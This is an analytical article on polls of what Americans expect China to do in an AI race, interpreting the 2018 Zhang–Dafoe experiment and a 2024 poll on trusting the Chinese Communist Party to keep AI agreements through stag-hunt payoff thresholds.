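# Surveys of what Americans, Chinese and others expect their rival to do in an AI race

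## Why beliefs about a rival matter, and what a survey must ask

An AI race is a contest in which countries, or companies inside them, try to lead by developing more powerful artificial intelligence as fast as possible, and accept less caution to do so. Most writing on the subject concerns the United States and China. Since 2018, academics and pollsters have asked Americans, Chinese and people elsewhere which country leads, whether their own government should hold back, and whether the other side would keep an agreement. The answers matter because of an old problem in international relations. Two governments may both prefer restraint (slowing, limiting or pausing AI development together) but race anyway because neither trusts the other to hold back. Whether a poll bears on that problem depends on exactly what the pollster asked. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend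 on what others choose, shows why.

### How two countries that prefer restraint can end up racing

The standard illustration comes from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave and catch a rabbit alone, though he likes rabbit less than stag, and then the others get nothing. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applies the story to arms. Each state's first choice is for everyone to disarm, its second is to keep its weapons while others disarm, its third is an arms competition, and its last is to be disarmed while others are armed.

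No hunter in the story wants to betray the others, but one may still leave because he thinks another has not understood the plan, cannot resist a rabbit, or doubts a third hunter. Jervis points out that if the hunter voices this suspicion, he makes things worse, because the others then have another reason to expect him to leave.

Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt or an assurance game. In the AI version, two countries each choose between restraint and racing without knowing what the other has chosen. Suppose each country values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, mutual racing at 2, and restraining alone at 0. In each cell below, the first number is one's own country's payoff and the second is the rival's.

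| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Own country restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Own country races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A country does better to restrain if its rival restrains (4 rather than 3) and to race if its rival races (2 rather than 0). So there are two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and in either one neither country gains by switching on its own. Mutual restraint gives both countries twice the payoff of mutual racing, but which outcome they reach depends on what each believes the other will do.

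Let p be the probability that the rival will restrain. Restraint then brings 4 with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages 4p. Racing brings 3 with probability p and 2 with probability 1 − p. Restraint is at least as good when

4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to p ≥ 2/3.

In this example, the threshold belief is a demanding two-thirds, meaning that a president does better by holding back only if he or she thinks the rival is at least that likely to hold back too. A president who wants both countries to hold back, and is 60 percent sure that the rival will, still does better by racing (an expected payoff of 2.6, against 2.4 for holding back).

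For any payoffs of this form, write R for the payoff when both restrain, T for racing alone (the "temptation"), D for both racing, and S for restraining alone (the "sucker's payoff"). The threshold is

p* = (D − S) / ((R − T) + (D − S)).

The difference D − S is what a country loses through misplaced trust, by restraining when the rival races. R − T is what it loses through misplaced suspicion, by racing against a rival that would have held back. The threshold is the first loss divided by the sum of the two. In the example, raising S from 0 to 1, so that being left behind hurts less, lowers the threshold from two-thirds to one half.

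People can therefore agree about a rival and still disagree about policy. Jervis recalls the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain. They disagreed about S, so a poll on Soviet intentions would not have settled the argument.

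The threshold can vary widely, even within one paper. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to build artificial superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability at nearly all cognitive work, is a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game. Its illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraining alone. The formula then gives a threshold of one-ninth, so a chance of Chinese restraint of about 11 percent would be enough for the United States to hold back. The paper also describes a United States on the verge of superintelligence that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America does not. If the United States considers the two disasters equally bad, it builds superintelligence because the first is less likely, and it would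 hold back only if it were at least 90 percent sure that China would too. Both cases are illustrations rather than estimates, but anyone who calls a poll result "pessimistic" has to say which threshold it falls short of.

### When expectations change nothing

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, with the other payoffs unchanged, restraint is at least as good as racing only if 4p ≥ 5p + 2(1 − p). That would require p to be at least 2, but a probability can't exceed 1. Racing is therefore better whatever the rival does, and no expectation about the rival supports restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and each ends up with 2 when both could have had 4. For a single choice, then, surveys of expectations matter if the payoffs have the assurance form, but not if they have this one.

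Whether the payoffs have that form is disputed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalizes the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses for safety while the other continues always loses security, so both cut safety work to the lowest workable level. This result is correct for that definition of security, but the definition has no term for an AI disaster that would hurt the country itself. The paper leaves out such a disaster because it treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a future one. Leaders are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma if they discount the later danger heavily, but may be in an assurance game if they don't.

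Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add the risk of disaster back in and let its severity vary. In their model, two states either race towards superintelligence, with an assumed 15 percent chance of catastrophe, or pause. The outcome depends on how far one state leads, how much winning is worth, how uncertain the technology is and, above all, how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be compared with the benefit of a safe win. Both race if they think it would be mild, and both pause, without needing any assurance from each other, if they think it would be bad enough. In another case, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable only in a middle region, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of trust, and there the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. They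 concede that the room for a pause looks limited at present. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. Its safer, more modest claim is that perceived risk determines which of these situations the states are in, and that perceptions can change.

In the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player who develops unsafely earns 2.4 a round against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, while two safe players earn 1 each. Two unsafe players therefore earn more per round than two safe ones, a pattern that game theorists call deadlock. The game becomes a dilemma only when players count the risk of a final disaster. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, and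 two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. The safe pair can expect more once the risk passes about 13 percent, though the unsafe move still earns more within each round.

Jervis adds two complications. If the players meet repeatedly with no fixed end, the prisoner's dilemma becomes much like a stag hunt, because each can respond to the other's last move. And if a mutual race is the worst outcome, worse even than restraining alone, the game becomes "Chicken", in which a player who expects the other to race has reason to give way. An American who says "China will race" would then be giving a reason for American restraint. The same survey answer can therefore be a reason to race, a reason to hold back, or neither, depending on what the respondent thinks is at stake.

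### Five things a survey can measure

Pollsters have asked the public many different questions about AI rivalry, and reports of the results tend not to distinguish between them. The questions fall into five kinds. The example wordings below are invented and written for an American respondent.

| What the question measures | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Perceived lead | "Which country is ahead in AI, the United States or China?" |
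| Preference for one's own country | "If China slowed its AI development, should the United States slow its own?" |
| Unconditional expectation | "Will China slow its AI development in the next five years?" |
| Conditional expectation | "If the United States slowed its AI development, how likely is it, from 0 to 100 percent, that China would slow too?" |
| Second-order belief | "Do China's leaders think that the United States would keep an agreement to slow AI?" |

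Beliefs about who is ahead are the least closely related to the game, since a person can think China is ahead and also think it would gladly stop. But the lead does affect the payoffs. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the incentive to race is strongest when the two sides are nearly level, because a small extra effort could then decide who wins.

Preferences are good evidence about payoffs only if the question specifies what the rival does. A survey can ask each person twice what the United States should do, once supposing that China slows down and once supposing that it does not. Someone who would have the United States slow down in the first case and race in the second has assurance preferences. Someone who would race in both has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma or of deadlock, and someone who would slow down in both does not need to trust China. A question that leaves China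 out cannot distinguish these groups. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That is a large majority for caution, but the result does not show how many of them would keep that view if China pressed ahead.

Confusing unconditional with conditional expectations is an easy mistake to make, and the most damaging one. Suppose an American assumes that the United States will race and that China will match whatever the United States does. She will tell a pollster that China is going to race but, if asked, will also say that China would stop if the United States did. Her first answer reflects a forecast about her own government, not pessimism about China. Only the second answer measures p, the number needed to apply the threshold.

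The simple derivation above left out this difference because it assumed that neither country could see the other's choice. Real governments watch each other, so let p be the chance that the rival restrains if one's own country does, and q the chance that it restrains if one's own country races. With the original payoffs, restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 3q + 2(1 − q), or p ≥ (2 + q)/4. If the rival is certain to race in response to racing, q is zero and the threshold drops from two-thirds to one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone yields 5, the threshold is also one half when q is zero. This is the sense in which repeated play can make restraint reasonable. A thorough survey would ask respondents to estimate both p and q.

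The survey would also ask for probabilities. Suppose everyone in a country thinks there is a 60 percent chance that China would reciprocate. A yes-or-no question would then find 100 percent of the public expecting restraint, even though everyone's estimate is below the two-thirds threshold. Most polls report only the share of people who give each answer, which does not show how likely those people think the outcome is.

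Second-order beliefs matter because the rival faces the same table. If China, too, will restrain itself only when it expects American restraint, then an American estimate of p must include a guess about what the Chinese expect. A wrong guess can seem sensible to the people making it. At the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, which Jervis quotes, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Senator Tom Connally agreed that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. They assumed Moscow knew the alliance was defensive, and on that assumption any Soviet objection was proof of guilt. American opinion later shifted: Jervis, writing in 1978, cites a survey in which 36 percent of US military officers considered Soviet motives primarily defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had been divided over whether the Soviet Union sought world conquest or merely expansion.

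That survey was about motives, which come close to what political scientists mean by trust. Andrew Kydd defines trust as a belief that the other side is "willing to reciprocate cooperation" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*). This is narrower than liking or admiring a country, so a poll on whether Americans have a favourable view of China does not measure it. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) shows that states can build trust through costly signals, provided that trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. More trust is not always wiser. Jervis gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

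### Whose beliefs count

Only a few people choose between racing and restraint: heads of government, the officials who advise them and would negotiate any agreement, and the heads of the laboratories that build the systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects statements from such people. President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"; a congressional commission proposed in 2024 a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first; and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has called for measures to speed up American innovation and slow down geopolitical rivals. These statements are about the value of winning (T and S in the notation above), and none includes an estimate of what China would do if the United States stopped. Leaders seldom answer questionnaires, so the surveys mostly cover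 the public, students and outside experts.

Public opinion can still matter indirectly, by constraining a leader. The US Senate has to approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, and senators answer to voters. Jervis observes that decision makers cannot bind their successors, so the next president may drop a promise of restraint that voters dislike, and a careful rival will take this into account. Public opinion can also make it easier for a leader to race. According to Rendall and colleagues, opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. That argument is presumably more persuasive to a public that expects the worst of China. The expectation may then help to bring about what it predicts, since China, which in their view is not evidently racing now, may feel compelled to race if the talk of a race takes hold. A poll of the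 public cannot by itself show how strong either effect is.

### Terms for reading the surveys

A trade-off question makes respondents choose between two goals, such as developing AI cautiously and beating China. Their choices reveal priorities, but the question can leave out the outcome that matters most. Jervis found an early case in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three possibilities (Britain builds, Russia builds, both build) and concluded that Britain should build, without considering that neither country might. A question that sets caution against beating China has the same gap, because it assumes that China won't slow down.

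In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to groups and show each group a different text or wording, so a difference in answers larger than chance would produce must come from what the groups read. The method is good at showing whether news of Chinese restraint, for example, changes minds, but it is less informative about what people believed beforehand.

Surveys also differ in how they recruit respondents. A probability panel selects its members at random from the population, for instance by drawing postal addresses. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, who often sign up online for small payments. Pollsters weight the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education, but weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody measured, and volunteers may well think about technology differently from other people.

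Sampling error is the part of a result's uncertainty that comes from questioning some people instead of everyone. The margin of error measures this uncertainty, but not the effects of question wording. For a simple random sample of 1,000 and an answer near 50 percent, the margin is about 3 percentage points either way at the usual 95 percent confidence level. It grows quickly as groups get smaller. If an experiment splits those 1,000 people into two halves, the difference between the halves has a margin of about 6 points, so a gap of 4 points could easily be chance. These calculations assume random selection. A margin reported for an opt-in panel also assumes that weighting has made the volunteers resemble everyone else.

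## The 2018 experiment on Americans' views of an AI arms race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported the first large survey of what Americans think about an AI race with China. Baobao Zhang was then a doctoral student at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI, a research group at the University of Oxford. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for them between 6 and 14 June 2018. They asked in some detail who respondents thought was ahead and what respondents wanted, but asked only in passing what they expected to happen.

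YouGov interviewed 2,387 people from its opt-in panel, narrowed them to 2,000 who matched the adult population in gender, age, race and education, and weighted the answers, partly by how people had voted in 2016. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis plan in advance, which stops researchers from trying different analyses until one produces a striking result. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund and Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for the work. The report calls its findings "more suggestive than conclusive".

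An earlier poll had touched on the subject. The Center for the Governance of AI lists among its references a 2018 Brookings Institution survey, which found that support for AI in warfare rises if adversaries are developing it. This preference depends on what the rival does, as in an assurance game, though it concerns weapons rather than the pace of AI development.

Zhang and Dafoe's survey and the survey of researchers that followed it are both dated. The 2018 questionnaire gives OpenAI as an example of a non-profit. Since then, the US government has opened its AI Action Plan by declaring a race for global dominance, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that Americans now name China as the more advanced country three times as often as they name their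 own.

### How Americans rated the two countries' research

Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned each respondent to rate how either the United States or China compared with other industrialised countries in AI research and development.

| Rating | United States (988 people) | China (1,012 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Best in the world | 10% | 7% |
| Above average | 36% | 45% |
| Average | 26% | 17% |
| Below average | 5% | 4% |
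| Don't know | 23% | 27% |

On a scale from 0 (below average) to 3 (best in the world), China scored 0.08 points higher, with a margin of about 0.06 either way. The gap is probably real but tiny, partly because the analysis counts every "don't know" as the overall average score, which pulls the two groups together. This rule appears in the Center for the Governance of AI's methods appendix, *Appendix A*. Without those answers, the gap is about 0.11, which is still small.

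*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the Center for the Governance of AI's chapter on these results, argues that Americans underestimate both countries. Few respondents called either country the best, although 34 percent of presenters at a leading AI conference in 2017 had an American affiliation and 23 percent a Chinese one, and the United States had 42 percent of the world's AI companies and China 23 percent. The chapter also warns that people may exaggerate China's ability relative to America's, which could worsen tensions between the two. It cites an estimate that China had about half the AI capability of the United States.

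The ratings are weak evidence that the public was exaggerating, though the worry is reasonable. "Above average" was a correct answer for China in 2018 even if China was half as capable as the United States, and someone who gave that answer could still have thought America was far ahead. No respondent compared the two countries directly. If Americans did wrongly think the countries were level, this could matter because, as Roussel and colleagues argue, the incentive to race is strongest when the two sides are close. Researchers at the Center for the Governance of AI proposed testing whether accurate figures would change opinions, but the 2018 survey did not do this.

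### The arms-race experiment

All 2,000 respondents read the same opening. Leading analysts, it said, believed that an AI arms race was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda, and command and control. A control group of 510 people read nothing more. Everyone else went on to one of three short texts, which the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* prints in full:

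- The nationalist text (505 people) reports the view of some military and industry leaders that the government should invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China, and work with technology companies to do it. It quotes a leaked memo by a National Security Council official, who compares China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risk text (493 people) warns that the two countries may rush to deploy military AI that they cannot fully understand or control, and that a catastrophic accident could follow, such as an automated escalation involving nuclear weapons. It ends with Elon Musk's opinion that national competition for AI superiority is the likeliest cause of a third world war.
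- The common-humanity text (492 people) gives the same warning word for word but ends with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation and also thought that, properly managed, it could do the world good.

Respondents then rated two statements, in random order, from strongly disagree (−2) to strongly agree (+2). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this may make the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this means giving up some American advantages. Its examples of cooperation were joint work between laboratories and common safety standards. Both statements included a drawback, which makes it harder to agree without thinking.

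| Text read after the opening | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The rest answered "neither" or "don't know". Each group had only about 500 people, so most of the gaps in the table could be due to chance. People who had read the war-risk text were less supportive of investing in military AI, which was the only effect Zhang and Dafoe could distinguish from zero.

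The researchers put the size of that effect at 27 percent, which matches the relative fall in the average score, from about 0.61 in the control group to 0.45 among those who read the war-risk text. Agreement fell by about 3 percentage points, while disagreement rose by about 6. The 27 percent figure depends on where the scale puts its zero. If the researchers had numbered the same five answers from 1 to 5, the averages would have been about 3.61 and 3.45, a fall of less than 5 percent. The report's own summary describes the effect better when it says that the text "slightly" reduced support.

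The fall is 0.17 points on a scale four points wide, and the published answers suggest a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.30. The true effect could therefore be almost nothing or nearly twice the reported size. This was also one of six comparisons, from three texts and two statements. If none of the texts had any effect, chance would still produce at least one gap this large about 9 percent of the time. The finding is believable, but it needs repeating before anyone bases a communication strategy on it.

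The common-humanity text contains the same warning about accidents and nuclear escalation as the war-risk text, yet its readers supported military investment as much as the control group did. This is another reason to interpret the war-risk result cautiously. The closing quotations may explain the difference. Musk blames competition between nations, which bears directly on the statement about keeping up with China, while Hawking ends by expressing hope about the technology. The war-risk result may also be partly due to chance. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the two texts differ in both speaker and message.

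The nationalist text, with its talk of a Chinese Manhattan Project, did not raise support for military investment. But everyone in the survey, including the control group, had already read an opening which said that China was investing billions in military AI. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of adding another alarming paragraph to that news. It could not measure how the news itself affects people who hear it for the first time, because no group went without the opening.

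### Whether people saw investment and cooperation as incompatible

Zhang and Dafoe found almost no correlation (−0.05) between Americans' support for cooperating with China and their support for spending more on military AI. A correlation runs from −1, where high scores on one question always go with low scores on the other, through 0, where the answers are unrelated, to +1. If Americans had thought of the two policies as opposites, those who favoured one would have tended to reject the other, and the correlation would have been strongly negative.

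The report adds that 29 percent of those who favoured cooperation also favoured more investment, which is hard to reconcile with the correlation. About half of all respondents favoured investment, so if the two answers were nearly unrelated, about half of those who favoured cooperation should have favoured it too. A share as low as 29 percent would mean that people who favoured one policy were considerably less likely to favour the other. The figure may refer to a narrower group of answers, so the correlation is safer to rely on.

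Even so, a correlation near zero has several possible causes. Some people agree with most survey statements, which raises the correlation and can hide a real conflict between the policies. Others may never have thought about the matter before the survey. Many may hold the consistent view that the US should keep up with China for now and cooperate if China will, which would be an assurance preference. Someone who wants the US to gain a lead first, so it can negotiate from strength, would give the same pair of answers.

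The correlation was −0.12 among readers of the war-risk text, compared with −0.06 in the control group. Center for the Governance of AI researchers take this as a sign that the text made people more likely to see the policies as mutually exclusive, and they conclude that warnings about an arms race have to explain the trade-off. But −0.12 is a very weak correlation, and the difference between the groups is well within what chance would produce in groups of 500. Later American polls instead made respondents choose between caution and beating China.

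### What the answers leave open about China

The experiment changed what some respondents wanted the United States to do, but it did not measure what they expected China to do. They all read at the start that China was already racing, and were then invited, in the cooperation statement, to imagine China agreeing to common standards. An American who rejected cooperation might have disliked the idea itself, or might have liked it but expected China to cheat, and the recorded answer would have been the same. In the terms of the assurance game, the first person has different payoffs, and the second has a low estimate of p, the probability that the rival would also hold back. A government would need different arguments to persuade each of them.

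Two other questions in the survey come closer to measuring expectations. On average, respondents gave a 60 percent chance that a US-China arms race in AI would affect people in the United States within ten years, and a 63 percent chance that it would affect people around the world. These forecasts are unconditional and cover both countries at once, so someone who blamed the United States for the race could give the same number as someone who blamed China.

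Zhang and Dafoe also asked, "how likely is it that the U.S. and China can cooperate?" on five AI problems, of which each respondent saw three. The average estimate was highest, at 48 percent, for making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. It was lowest, at 40 percent, for preventing AI surveillance from violating privacy and civil liberties, an issue on which the two governments openly disagree. On the safety question, 28 percent of respondents put the chance of cooperation above 60 percent, 32 percent put it below 40 percent, and 13 percent did not know.

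Respondents gave probabilities, which most later polls do not collect. The average of 48 percent shows that in 2018 Americans as a group did not regard cooperation with China on AI safety as hopeless. The figure is not an estimate of p, so it should not be compared with the two-thirds needed in the worked example or the one-ninth implied by the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*. Whether two countries "can cooperate" depends on both of them, and a respondent who thought China willing and the United States unwilling would have given a low figure. The question also does not suppose that America moves first or that the two countries have signed anything.

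### What machine-learning researchers thought of the two militaries

The same research group later surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers who had published at two of the field's top conferences. It published the results in 2021 and compared them with the public's answers from 2018. One question was how much respondents trusted various organisations to develop AI in the public interest.

The public trusted the military more than machine-learning researchers did. In the 2018 survey, 49 percent of the public had a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in the US military, about the same as for university researchers (50 percent), and these two groups ranked highest. The machine-learning researchers placed high trust in international and scientific organisations, and little in national militaries. They would therefore have been less receptive than the public to an appeal to stay ahead of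 China through military AI, even though that effort depended on their work.

The comparison is limited evidence of how rivals view each other. Only researchers working in the United States answered the questions about the American and Chinese militaries, so the survey has no matching view from researchers in China. The public's list in 2018 contained no Chinese organisation, so the public and the researchers can be compared on the US military but not on China's. The question also did not measure trust in Kydd's sense, the belief that the other side would return cooperation. A researcher could doubt that either military would develop AI for the public good and still expect both to keep an agreement that inspectors could verify.

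## An American poll on whether China would keep an AI agreement

In a short political poll, the polling firm McLaughlin & Associates asked Americans whether China would keep a promise to hold back, which Zhang and Dafoe never asked. American pollsters do not seem to have come closer to the question since. The firm questioned 2,000 registered voters online between 11 and 14 May 2024. America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) presents the results in eleven slides, and RealClearWorld (2024), a site that collects links on foreign affairs, had linked to them by 29 June.

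America's New Majority Project describes itself as an initiative of Gingrich 360, with McLaughlin & Associates as its polling partner. Gingrich 360 is the consultancy of Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House. Neither the slides nor the project's self-description names an outside funder.

The firm sent invitations at random within geographic areas it drew to match general election turnout. It reports a margin of error of plus or minus 2.2 points, which assumes a random sample, but the slides do not explain how the people it invited got onto its lists. The sample is also fairly old, with 43 percent of the voters over 55, which matters because older voters trusted China much less.

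### The four questions

The slides show four questions, in this order.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Should policy let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, or limit its development? | As quickly as possible 19%, limits 66%, don't know 15% |
| Slowing American AI could make China the world leader. Which is the greater risk to Americans' safety? | Rapid American development 36%, Chinese leadership 43%, don't know 22% |
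| How much do you trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with agreements limiting AI? | A great deal 4%, somewhat 14%, no trust 74%, don't know 9% |
| The opening question again | As quickly as possible 33%, limits 50%, don't know 17% |

Voters reported how much trust they had "in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential international agreements" that would limit AI development. Their answers show what they would expect China to do if an agreement existed, which is the expectation the assurance game requires and most polls leave out. Majorities of Republicans (82 percent), independents (74 percent) and Democrats (66 percent) had no trust. Some foreign-policy experts share this distrust.

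### Why 74 percent distrust is not a 26 percent chance of compliance

The 74 percent is a share of voters, none of whom gave a probability, because the poll offered three levels of trust and no numbers. A voter who answered "no trust" could be sure that China would cheat, or could distrust anything the party says but think it might well comply out of self-interest. The other 26 percent didn't all expect compliance, since about a third of them had no opinion.

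Turning the answers into an average belief therefore takes an assumption about what each answer means. Suppose the voters with no trust put the chance of compliance at 0.2 and everyone else puts it at 0.7. The average is

0.74 × 0.2 + 0.26 × 0.7 = 0.148 + 0.182 = 0.33.

More pessimistic assumptions of 0.05 and 0.5 would give 0.17, and more optimistic ones of 0.5 and 0.9 would give 0.60. All three averages fit the same poll result, and all three fall between the one-ninth threshold implied by the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap* and the two-thirds threshold in the first worked example. Whether the poll is evidence for racing therefore depends at least as much on what people think is at stake as on how much they trust China.

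Nobody in the example holds the average belief of 0.33, since 26 percent put the probability of compliance at 0.7 and 74 percent put it at 0.2. With a threshold of two-thirds, the first group would do better to favour restraint and the second to favour racing. A politician counting votes would care more about the size of each group than about the average.

An agreement with inspections could change the answer. China would be more likely to comply if it expected inspectors to catch it, because it would have less to gain from cheating. The United States would also lose less by being deceived, because it could resume development before it had fallen far behind. Suppose early detection raises the value of restraining alone from 0, as in the first worked example, to 1.6 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. The threshold then falls from two-thirds to 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, so the average belief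 of 0.33 is high enough without anyone trusting China more. The distrustful majority, at 0.2, would still be below the threshold, but they would need to raise their estimate only to 0.3.

These payoffs are invented, but they show that it is consistent for a voter to have no trust in the Chinese Communist Party and still want an inspected agreement with it. The poll did not mention inspection, so it can't show how many voters hold both views. Another poll gives some idea of how much mentioning a safeguard can change the answers. *The AI Safety Majority*, a June 2026 report by the AI Policy Institute, which does research and polling on advanced AI, found that 57 percent of likely voters supported banning local data centers when the alternative was a center with no AI rules, and 38 percent did when the alternative came with safety rules. Data centers are a very different subject from arms control,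 but adding inspectors to an agreement could easily change support for it by as much.

Americans who distrust China can also favour shared institutions. Respondents in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, a survey of American attitudes to AI governance, took a very unfavourable view of Chinese dominance in AI, but they preferred multinational and public-private partnerships to the US government alone for managing powerful systems. A multinational partnership need not include China, so this is limited evidence of support for an agreement with Beijing.

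### What moved voters towards faster development

Between the first question and its repetition, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 percentage points, from 19 to 33 percent. Support for limits fell by 16 points, from 66 to 50 percent, and the share who said they didn't know rose by 2 points. America's New Majority Project mistakenly calls the rise in support for speed "a 14% increase", when that support grew by about three-quarters relative to its starting level. The group also says in its slides that 14 percent of Americans changed their opinion, but 14 points is the net change, and more people may have switched, some of them in the other direction.

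The shift is too large for sampling error to explain. The questions about China probably caused much of it, but how much is uncertain because there was no control group. A better design would have asked half the voters unrelated questions instead of the ones about China, then repeated the question about AI policy. People with weak opinions often answer differently the second time, and a question that begins with "Now", straight after two about China, encourages them to reconsider. Zhang and Dafoe's nationalist text had no such effect, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because everyone in that experiment had read about Chinese investment before answering.

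The second question also mentions a risk of slowing down, that China could take the lead, but no benefit. It has the same gap that Jervis found in the 1903 railway memorandum, because it covers American restraint only in the case where China presses on. Voters were asked about agreements after being warned that American caution could hand the lead to the Chinese Communist Party, which may also have raised the distrust figure.

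*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,202 adults by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, presented both sides. Respondents were given five arguments for and five against a proposal to make certain AI programs pass tests before use. Majorities found every opposing argument convincing, including the warning that caution would hurt innovation, but 79 percent still favoured the proposal at the end. People can find an argument convincing and still reject its conclusion after hearing the reply. The comparison shows that a one-sided prompt is a poor guide to how voters would respond to a real debate. It does not show that the 2024 shift would have vanished if respondents had heard both sides, because none of these arguments was about China.

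The slides break the answers down by generation, and these figures offer the best hint of a link between distrust and racing.

| Generation | No trust in the party to comply | "As quickly as possible", first time | Second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation Z (the youngest) | 30% | 34% | 35% |
| Millennials | 65% | 25% | 33% |
| Generation X | 83% | 16% | 36% |
| Baby boomers and older | 89% | 14% | 30% |

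Among the youngest voters, 49 percent had at least some trust that the party would comply, and the questions about China hardly changed their views on speed. The two oldest groups had almost no trust, and their views moved by 16 to 20 points. This roughly fits what we would expect if many voters had assurance preferences, because someone who wants limits but doubts that China would observe them has a reason to change position once China comes up.

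Another possible explanation is that younger voters kept their views because a Chinese lead worries them less, whatever they think of Beijing's promises. Only 23 percent of Generation Z considered Chinese leadership the greater risk to Americans' safety, compared with 49 percent of the oldest group. In the notation of the game, younger voters may differ from older voters in S, the payoff from being left behind, as well as in p. The slides give only group totals, so they can't be used to separate the two by checking whether the individual voters who distrusted China were the ones who changed their minds.

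The results for the youngest voters also call for some caution. About 300 people in the sample were under 30, and 16 percent of Generation Z expressed a great deal of trust in the party, four times the overall share. Some of them may have answered carelessly. In its own online poll, the AI Policy Institute gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks, but the 2024 slides don't mention any such checks.

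### The party's name and the sponsor's interest

The trust question uses the name "Chinese Communist Party" instead of "China". The party controls the Chinese government, so the name is accurate, but it probably draws more hostile answers than "China" or "the Chinese government" would. A survey experiment could test this, but the slides don't describe one.

In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which was the bigger risk, lightly regulated AI companies or strict rules that might let "countries like China" take the lead. Light regulation worried 43 percent and strict rules 33 percent, nearly the reverse of the 2024 result, in which Chinese leadership worried more people than rapid American development. Naming China may have contributed to this. But the two polls are only loosely comparable, because they are almost two years apart and their questions differ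 in many other ways. For example, the 2026 question mentions companies, which many voters distrust for other reasons.

The sponsor had reasons to want a strong reaction. Gingrich 360's *Business Inquires* page offers prospective clients polling and focus groups "to identify winning messages and mobilize support". In a passage on how to use the data, the project's summary of the AI poll notes that the threat of Chinese leadership "can soften support for restrictions on AI development". Pollsters often test a message by asking for an opinion, presenting an argument and asking again, as this poll did. The second set of answers is better evidence of how well the message works than of what voters thought before they heard it. The sponsor's interest doesn't make the figures false. The slides include the question wording, and both the slides and the summary report that most voters wanted limits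 at the start and that more still wanted limits than speed at the end.

The most serious omission may be that pollsters did not ask voters how far they trusted their own government to comply with the same agreement. If 60 percent had no trust in Washington either, the 74 percent figure for China would mostly reflect a low opinion of governments or treaties in general, whereas if the share were only 20 percent, it would reflect something about China in particular. The question would also have helped show what Americans think China expects of the United States, since an American who expects the United States to cheat has reason to think that China expects it too.

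### What pollsters have asked since

No American poll from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the trust question or asked whether China would slow down if the United States did, although a single item in a long questionnaire is easy to miss. Voters' opinions may have changed since the trust question was asked. In May 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) found that 47 percent of registered voters called China an enemy, which it described as "a new low". That is a milder view of China, but it doesn't show whether voters expect China to keep an agreement, since countries can keep agreements with their enemies.

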